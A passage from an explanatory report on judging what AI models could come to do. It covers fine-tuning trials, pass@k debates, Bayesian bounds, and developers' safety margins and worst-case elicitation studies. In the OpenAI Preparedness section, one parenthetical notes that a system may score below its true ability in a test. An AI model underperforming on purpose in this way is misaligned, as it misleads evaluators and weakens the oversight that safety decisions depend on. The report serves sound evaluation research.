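To check that such a small dose of post-training was informative, they gave it to the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the result with Alibaba's own post-trained version. The model given the small dose scored higher on 10 of 13 benchmarks, so the dose is enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant, at least by these benchmarks. A tester choosing among several models also needs to know whether the dose ranks them in the same order as full post-training would, and a check on one model can't establish that.

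In two long intervals, the scores of the base model were almost flat while the scores after fine-tuning kept rising:

| Pre-training so far | Base-model score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion tokens | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 7 trillion tokens | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 trillion tokens | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 11.5 trillion tokens | 65.21 | 72.93 |

A developer who looked only at the base model might have stopped the run at 4.1 trillion tokens, or changed a recipe that was working. But the two columns come from different collections of benchmarks, so the base-model tests may have been less sensitive to what the model was learning. Checkpoints in the first interval also went through the examples twice and those in the second only once, so the two intervals are hard to compare. Cai and colleagues did only one fine-tuning run per checkpoint and warn against reading much into small differences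 between neighbouring checkpoints.

They also compared how the checkpoints ranked before and after fine-tuning. The rank correlation was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among 10 later ones, so the base-model score was a poor way to choose a late checkpoint. Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained would have worked better. The published scores give that ranking a correlation of 0.96 in both groups, and the last checkpoint in each group was the best. The trials were good evidence that pre-training was still helping, but a developer who took the latest checkpoint would have made the same choice without them.

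#### How long the lesson should last

Cai and colleagues also compared their finished base model with the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave both models the same fine-tuning and tested them repeatedly during it. They defined a model's *learning aptitude* as the slope and starting level of a line fitted to its scores against the logarithm of the number of training steps. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, and SWE-bench Pro tests software engineering.

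| Benchmark and model | First score | Last score | Points gained per tenfold increase in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 801-30B-A3B | 31.3 (step 55) | 48.7 (step 3,485) | 8.6 |
| BFCL, Qwen3 | 40.0 (step 55) | 46.3 (step 3,485) | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 801-30B-A3B | 27.0 (step 30) | 43.4 (step 1,922) | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3 | 0 (step 30) | 8.8 (step 1,922) | 5.0 |

On BFCL, a tester who stopped at step 55 would have chosen Qwen3, but 801-30B-A3B was ahead in every measurement from step 697 onwards. These real models reversed order just as the invented systems A and B did. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3 still scored zero at step 120, so a trial of that length would have shown no learning.

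The slopes may be steeper for 801-30B-A3B because it had already been trained on tasks similar to those in these two benchmarks, rather than because it is a better learner in general. In the last stage of its pre-training, 15% of the data was records of AI agents at work, largely on software.

### Predicting a complete run from its first 100 steps

A tester with records of many earlier runs can learn what the early signs in a short trial usually lead to. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, carried out over 1,300 complete fine-tuning runs on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different datasets and training settings. They recorded the accuracy that each run finally reached on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge. They then looked for features that could predict it, and reduced a list of more than 50 to 24:

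- Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates, the variety of its vocabulary, and how predictable a language model finds its text.
- Ten describe the first 100 training steps, including how fast and how steadily the error fell, how far the parameters moved, and how much the error changed when the researchers nudged the parameters.

They trained a predictor made of many small decision trees on some of the runs and tested it on 370 others.

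| Method | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| Extending the error from the first 100 steps in a straight line | 7.43 |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| Features of the first 100 steps only | 3.38 |
| ProxyLM, which uses the results of smaller models | 2.11 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 |

With all 24 features, 95% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score. Running the trial for 200 steps instead of 100 barely improved the predictions. The methods in the first and third rows both use the first 100 steps, but the third has less than half the error. The predictor in the third row used more measurements and learned from hundreds of finished runs, while extending a line requires assuming that the rest of the run will resemble the start.

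Many of these runs seem to have damaged the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct normally scores above 70% on MMLU without fine-tuning, but only 3% of the held-out runs finished above 70%, and only 44% finished above 50%. In one run that ended at 20.2%, three quarters of the examples were near-duplicates and the error had fallen erratically. After Luo and colleagues cleaned the data and lowered the learning rate, the score rose to 48.7%. A good part of the predictor's accuracy must therefore come from recognising harmful training. With a pass mark of 55%, Luo and colleagues could skip enough runs to save 58% of the computing while keeping 94.5% of the successful ones. But recognising harmful training is a different task from predicting how much good training could improve a model.

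The method worked less well on two other models, for which Luo and colleagues had fewer runs. The typical error was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 runs, and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B, with 450. They trained a new predictor for each model on that model's own runs, so these results don't test whether a predictor built for one model works on another. They expect that a substantially different model would need at least a small set of its own complete runs. All their runs used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a new and very large model, nobody is likely to have hundreds of complete runs to train a predictor on.

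### Whether a lesson reveals an ability or creates one

Suppose a model's score on a chemistry exam rises from 10 to 60 after an hour of fine-tuning. The model may have learned some chemistry, or it may already have been able to answer the questions and learned to write its answers in the format the marking program accepts. If it only learned the format, a second hour will probably add little, but a model that is learning chemistry may still improve a lot. The difference is also urgent for dangerous abilities, because someone may already be able to use a hidden one with a good prompt.

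In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that language models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches them which format to use. Its supporters pointed out that a thousand examples, a few changed parameters or a well-designed prompt could be enough to turn a base model into a useful assistant, but they had no common scale for comparing these methods.

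#### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure all three in bits. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model:

C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

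Here T is the task, δ is the score, θ is the model's parameters and P is the program. A program can put a prompt in front of each question, train the model on examples first, or add new parameters. Its length includes any prompt, examples or parameters it contains, but not standard software libraries. The researchers compress prompts and examples with the model itself. Text with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Text that the model already expects therefore adds little to the program's length.

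Some of the programs are very short. The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 90 words of plain text, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

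Using the same programs, Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get an Olmo3-7B with random parameters to score at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pre-training. The pre-trained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After the developers' own post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, so post-training seems to have made the ability much easier to reach. But the post-training data included practice problems for GSM8K, which may explain some of this.

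As with Kolmogorov complexity, these figures are only upper limits. A short program is also weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it seems, since its length doesn't show how much computing it does. The rules of chess and a procedure for learning through self-play would fit into a few kilobytes. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random parameters and, by this method, became stronger than the best chess programs of its time. Superhuman chess therefore has low complexity by this measure, even for an untrained network that can't play at all. The argument for a hidden ability is much stronger when the short program is only a prompt, because the model can't learn anything lasting from a prompt.

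#### Fine-tuning without pre-training

If fine-tuning only revealed what a model had learned in pre-training, it would achieve nothing with a model that had not been pre-trained. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models and with models of the same design that had random parameters. They fine-tuned both kinds on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions to either mathematics or programming problems. They also briefly pre-trained a third group on 10 billion tokens of general text.

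| Training | Mathematics competitions, 7 billion parameters | Programming contests, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full pre-training, no fine-tuning | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 27.1% | 51.0% |
| Brief pre-training and fine-tuning | 39.2% | 53.9% |
| Full pre-training and fine-tuning | 47.9% | 60.3% |

The models with no pre-training easily beat the base models trained on 18 trillion tokens, even though Hassid and colleagues graded the base models leniently in this comparison. So fine-tuning on this scale can create an ability. But the ability was narrow. With or without pre-training, models fine-tuned only on mathematics did badly at programming, and vice versa.

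The results of Hassid and colleagues do not contradict those of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose untrained models failed after much less training. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, the millions of long solutions that Hassid and colleagues used would make a very long program, probably gigabytes even after compression. Those solutions also came from strong existing models, so the untrained networks benefited indirectly from those models' pre-training. Mathematics and programming contests are also favourable cases because they require little general knowledge. A model with no pre-training would probably do much worse on a history exam.

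The experiment suggests that giving the same training to a copy of the model with random parameters is a useful control for any training trial. Anything that copy can do afterwards must have come from the training. The rest of the pre-trained model's score is harder to attribute, because pre-training can also help a model learn new things faster. Hassid and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference in their results. In most of their comparisons, brief pre-training on general text, with no mathematics or programming added, closed between 25% and 84% of the gap. They attribute this to better starting parameters and a basic grasp of language. The smallest models did not benefit.

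### Success within k attempts

Hassid and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on examples. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the successful attempts itself, which makes it more plausible that training merely repeats what the model could already do. Researchers have tried to settle this by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, a measure known as pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

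pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice, a tester makes n attempts at a problem, counts the c successes, and calculates the chance that a random choice of k of those attempts includes at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one success in four attempts, the estimate for k = 2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

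A model can learn to solve more problems in one attempt but fewer when it is given many attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a base model's success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers its rate on another from 2% to 0%. The average rises from 11% to 45%, but the trained model can no longer solve the second problem, which the base model would probably solve within a few hundred attempts.

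| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared several families of models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, but reduced the range of problems they could solve at all. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

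One reply is that the measure counts lucky guesses as successes. The answer to every problem in the American competition AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of producing the right answer to a given problem within 1,000 attempts. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that standard, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even with many attempts. This objection applies less to programming, where it is hard to pass a good set of tests by guessing.

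Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or too uniform. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that its base model had failed at every attempt. Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it did not learn to do when it was trained to imitate correct solutions to the same problems.

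Sampling cannot establish that a base model is unable to solve a problem. If the model fails 256 times out of 256, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence, and even a rate of one in 10,000 gives reinforcement learning something to reward if the model makes enough attempts. The distinction between rare and absent abilities is even less useful for long tasks, because a model that gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter tasks then makes each step reliable, the model has gained an ability on any test that allows a realistic number of attempts. The base model could already do the whole task only in the sense that a laptop can already run any program somebody might write.

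A base model's success within many attempts seems to be a good indication of what a short course of reinforcement learning will make reliable. This fits the earlier finding that checkpoints of a single model that solved more problems at least once generally also solved more after reinforcement learning. But success within many attempts is a poor upper limit on what a longer course could achieve. Yue and colleagues studied models from 2025 or before, and reinforcement learning now uses thousands of different environments and hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Hassid and colleagues.

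## Combining the evidence and setting bounds

A tester may end up with a record of similar systems, some scores on related abilities and a failed training trial, which don't all point the same way. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides a way to combine them. The tester starts with the odds that one kind of evidence suggests and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each further piece of evidence:

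new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the system will acquire the ability) / (chance of this evidence if it won't)

Suppose 40% of similar systems acquired the target ability within a stated period. The odds for a new model are 40 to 60, or 2/3. The model also does well on related abilities, which is three times as likely if it will acquire the target ability as if it won't. This raises the odds to 2/3 × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%. A copy of the model then fails a training trial, which is half as likely if the model will acquire the ability as if it won't. This lowers the odds to 2 × 1/2 = 1, a probability of 50%.

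Counting models may make this easier to follow. Of 1,000 models like this one, 400 will acquire the ability and 600 won't. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second have the related abilities, that is 240 and 120 models. If 40% of those 240 and 80% of those 120 fail the trial, 96 models in each group have the related abilities and fail the trial.

A failure in a very short trial should change the estimate much less. If 90% of the models that eventually succeed would fail a trial that short, along with all of those that never succeed, the ratio is 0.9 rather than 0.5, and the final probability is 64%.

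The ratios are estimates, usually from few cases. Suppose the ratio of 3 comes from 30 earlier models. Of the 10 that acquired the target, 6 had the related abilities, and of the 20 that didn't, 4 had them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 8.3, so the final probability could be from 27% to 73%, even if the other figures are exactly right.

### Evidence with a shared cause

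The tester can multiply by 3 only if the ratio holds among the kind of systems that supplied the 40%. Suppose it came from 190 earlier models, 100 large and 90 small, and the new model is large.

| Earlier models | Acquired the target | Never acquired it |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with the related abilities | 36 | 36 |
| Large, without them | 4 | 24 |
| Small, with the related abilities | 0 | 9 |
| Small, without them | 0 | 81 |

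Of the 40 models that acquired the target, 36 (90%) had the related abilities. Of the 150 that never did, 45 (30%) had them, so the ratio is 3. But much of that difference is due to size, since the small models seldom had the related abilities and never acquired the target. Among the large models, the figures are 90% and 60%, so the ratio is 1.5.

The starting figure of 40% already comes from large models, so a tester who multiplies the odds by 3 counts the benefit of size twice. With a ratio of 1.5, the related abilities raise the odds from 2/3 to 1. If the failed trial still halves the odds, the final probability is 33% instead of 50%.

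Size is only one possible shared cause. If exam questions have leaked onto the web, the leak can raise the scores of similar systems, the model's own scores on related tests and its results in a training trial. A model whose pre-training included many records of AI agents at work may do well both on tests of related abilities and in a short course on using tools. All the evidence also comes from existing training methods, so a better method could make every part of the estimate too low.

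Shared causes also limit the benefit of averaging several forecasts, much as a shared ancestor limits the benefit of averaging the scores of similar systems. But dependence can sometimes make evidence stronger. If an ability requires both good planning and good programming, finding one in a model may be only weak evidence that it will acquire the ability, while finding both may be strong evidence. A tester with enough records can estimate the ratio for the whole combination instead of guessing, but few testers have records of many models with the same combination.

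### Checking old predictions

A tester who writes down predictions can later compare them with what happened. This can expose double counting even when nobody has identified the shared cause, because predictions that count the same evidence twice tend to be too confident.

Suppose a tester has given 90% ranges for the scores of 40 systems, and only 26 of the scores, or 65%, fell inside. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 1.8 times as wide. For predictions of whether a system will acquire an ability, the tester can group the cases by stated probability. If the ability appeared in 67% of the cases given 80%, and in 33% of those given 20%, the tester has been overconfident in both directions. Taking the square root of the odds corrects this by changing odds of 4 (80%) to 2 (67%) and odds of 1/4 (20%) to 1/2 (33%).

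This works only if the tester made the predictions before seeing the results and kept the ones that failed. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted the Llama 3.1 405B results from formulas they had already published. Zhang and colleagues' boundary for mathematics was just as useful a check, because too many later models exceeded it, which showed where the method needed wider margins.

Forty predictions from one year may also amount to far fewer independent tests. If a new training method arrives in June, it can make all the predictions for the second half of the year too low. A tester whose record covers only years without such a change can't tell from it how large these errors can be.

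### What successes and failures show

Some decisions need a bound rather than a probability. A single success can supply a lower bound on what a system could learn. If a trainer spends $200,000 training a checkpoint in environment 3 and the trained system then passes a sound test, the system can learn the ability that way at that cost. The system must not have been able to pass the test with leaked answers or a lucky guess. The trainer may need more runs to find out how often the method works, and somebody else may find a cheaper one, but later failures don't invalidate the bound.

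If the trainer fails, the system may be unable to learn the ability within that budget, or the trainer may have chosen poor data, stopped too early or needed a method that nobody has invented. To get an upper bound, the tester must also make assumptions about who else might train the system, such as that nobody will have more skill, better methods or a budget above $1 million. If a new method then makes training three times as efficient, the bound no longer covers anyone with more than about $333,000, because they can do more than the tester did.

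#### Liu's inner and outer limits

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, shows how to set inner and outer limits on what a system can do. Liu describes behaviour by *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. The inner limit contains the policies that a tester has got the system to carry out, along with random mixtures of them. The outer limit comes from *probes*, tasks the tester uses to find out how well the system can do at best. Each probe rules out every policy that would do better on that task than the system's best, and the outer limit contains the policies that remain after all the probes.

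Suppose there are two situations, each with one right action. The tester gets the system to follow a policy that is right 90% of the time in situation 1 and 40% in situation 2, and another that does the reverse. If the two situations are equally common, either policy is right 65% of the time. Suppose also that the tester is sure the system's best possible results, both in each situation and on average, are at most 5 points higher than the best of these. The system can then be right at most 95% of the time in either situation, and at most 70% on average.

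These results put bounds on the system's score on an untried task in which situation 1 comes up three quarters of the time. The system can get at least 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5%, because the tester has seen a policy that achieves this. The best policy inside the outer limit is right 95% of the time in situation 1 and 45% in situation 2, which gives an upper bound of 82.5%. If the best possible results could be 15 points above those the tester obtained, the upper bound would rise to 90% and the lower bound would stay at 77.5%.

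Liu's theorem about these limits assumes:

- a finite list of situations and actions, chosen in advance;
- a fixed system with a fixed budget for each task;
- a limit on how much any mistake can cost;
- a policy for each probe that is close to the best the system can achieve.

When the tester estimates the results from samples, every situation must also have some chance of coming up, and the samples must be fresh and independent. The condition about nearly optimal policies is the hardest to meet, because a tester who knew how to get nearly the best from a system would already have solved the elicitation problem. If that condition fails, the supposed outer limit may exclude things the system can do.

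The number of probes needed can also be enormous. For two situations with two actions each, Liu's formula guarantees limits accurate to within 0.1, on Liu's measure of distance between policies, with at most 6,561 probes. For ten situations, that number rises to about 3.5 × 10²². Fewer may be enough, but Liu also proves a minimum for exact measurements, and with ten situations that minimum grows about 23-fold each time the permitted error halves.

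A finite set of probes cannot settle what a system will do in an open-ended range of situations. For yes-or-no actions, Liu proves that the worst-case error after m exact probes is half the total probability of the situations outside the m most common. If the 1,000 most common situations make up 80% of the work, 1,000 probes leave an error of up to 0.1. If no situation recurs exactly, the error can be 0.5 after any number of probes, which is no better than guessing that the system will answer yes half the time. The theorem covers systems whose behaviour in one situation is unrelated to their behaviour in the next. Language models are usually more regular, but relying on this regularity adds another assumption.

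Liu's limits apply to a fixed system, and training changes the system. One could treat the model and a trainer with a fixed budget as a single system, but the tester would then have to train the model nearly optimally for every probe.

A lack of information can set an upper bound on a system's accuracy, regardless of the trainer's skill. Suppose two equally common situations look identical to the system but require opposite answers. Liu proves that the system can be right at most half the time on average, however much it reasons. More training would not help while the inputs stay identical. A new tool or document that let the system tell the two situations apart would remove the limit.

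### How developers allow for later gains

A safety decision often doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 units if a model acquired a dangerous ability. The safeguards are worth having whenever the probability is above 10%, so estimates of 33% and 50% lead to the same choice. The harder problem for developers is that a model may gain abilities after testing, when users give it better tools or train it further.

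In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, the main allowance is stronger elicitation. OpenAI commits to testing models at their highest settings with the best available supporting software, in a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. It also gives fine-tuning the model as an example of what testers should do if they plan to release its parameters. OpenAI nonetheless treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. (A system may also perform below its ability in a test, so even thorough elicitation can give too low a result.)

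OpenAI decides whether to retest based on events such as a substantial new agent, a plan to let users fine-tune a model, or an update that is unexpectedly more capable. It also monitors improvements in elicitation and reassesses its tests as needed. If an earlier model was below the threshold that requires strong safeguards, its fine-tuned descendants ordinarily need no extra measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exception saves a lot of work, but it relies on inferring what the fine-tuned models can do from what the earlier model could do.

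OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its example is a decision rule rather than a number of points. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI applied the same rule in August 2026 to its then-unreleased model Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reported that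 further evidence had put the model at the Critical level.

The precaution was therefore justified in this case, but one case is weak evidence that the rule is well calibrated, since a developer who assumed that every model had crossed the threshold would also have been right about Astra. OpenAI had announced on August 18, two weeks before it confirmed Astra's level, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

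Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and includes the evidence about their abilities. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The schedule ensures that Anthropic reconsiders old models, although the company need not repeat every test.

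Anthropic also allows for expected progress in its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe *or expect* a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. For some of the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model would be safe even if someone stole or modified it.

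Google DeepMind's policy includes a "material capability change assessment", which checks whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful new abilities, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy. The policy also uses *alert thresholds*, which are meant to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level.

#### How large a margin should be

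The size of a margin depends on how often a developer retests and how well it elicits abilities. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of 60. Better tools and methods could add up to 3 points a month, and the developer retests every four months. Elicitation may have missed 8 points, and the test itself may be wrong by 4. To be safe if all of these happen together, the margin must be

3 × 4 + 8 + 4 = 24 points

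The developer should therefore act when the model scores 36. Retesting every two months would reduce the margin to 18 points and raise the alert level to 42. These figures are invented, and a real developer would find the monthly gain the hardest to estimate.

Retesting allows a smaller margin only if the developer can still act on the result. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it. Once it has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies, so the margin has to cover improvements for as long as people might use the copies.

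### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, in order to estimate the most harm a capable adversary could do with it in those subjects. They assumed the adversary had technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

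Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with other models whose parameters were public and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level below Critical. The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3 overall. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either subject. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

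This is much better evidence about potential than a test of the released version would have been, because Wallace and colleagues deliberately looked for a bad case. It is still an upper bound only under their assumptions about the adversary, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning might achieve more than they managed. They did not give the other open models the same fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. They also warn that a series of releases could raise the abilities of open models to a dangerous level, even if each release adds only a little.

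### Two complaints about margins

Critics can object that margins based on known methods are too small, because the most important methods may not have been invented yet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 policy, makes the related point that tests provide lower bounds, while safety decisions need upper bounds. A developer can describe a result as a lower bound and still choose too small a margin.

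Past surprises help in choosing a margin, but there are few of them. Suppose five earlier inventions added 3, 4, 6, 9 and 20 points to what existing models could do after training. A margin of 20 points would have covered them all. If the next invention is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, it has a 1 in 6 chance of adding more than 20. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 would take a record of 19 comparable inventions, and even then the next one might be of a different kind. A developer who cannot accept that risk either needs safeguards that would still work if the estimate were wrong or has a reason not to release the model's parameters.

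The opposite complaint is that speculation about potential can justify any restriction. No test can prove that a system will never acquire an ability under any possible training, so a regulator who demanded such proof could ban every model. If the regulator can always dismiss a failed attempt to train the ability by imagining a more skilful trainer, the developer has no way to satisfy the regulator. Restrictions can also deprive a hospital of a useful diagnostic tool, or a security team of a model that would have found flaws before attackers did.

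This is a good argument against unlimited claims about potential, but not against all restrictions based on potential. A regulator can specify the ability, the period, the kind of trainer, the budget and the probability that would justify a restriction. For example, a developer might have to show that a team with $5 million and current methods has less than a 5% chance of producing a certain ability within a year. Evidence could then count for or against the restriction. Sixty failures in independent training runs might meet the standard if the runs fairly represented what such teams would try. One success would show that at least one route existed, and the next step would be to estimate how likely a team is to find it.
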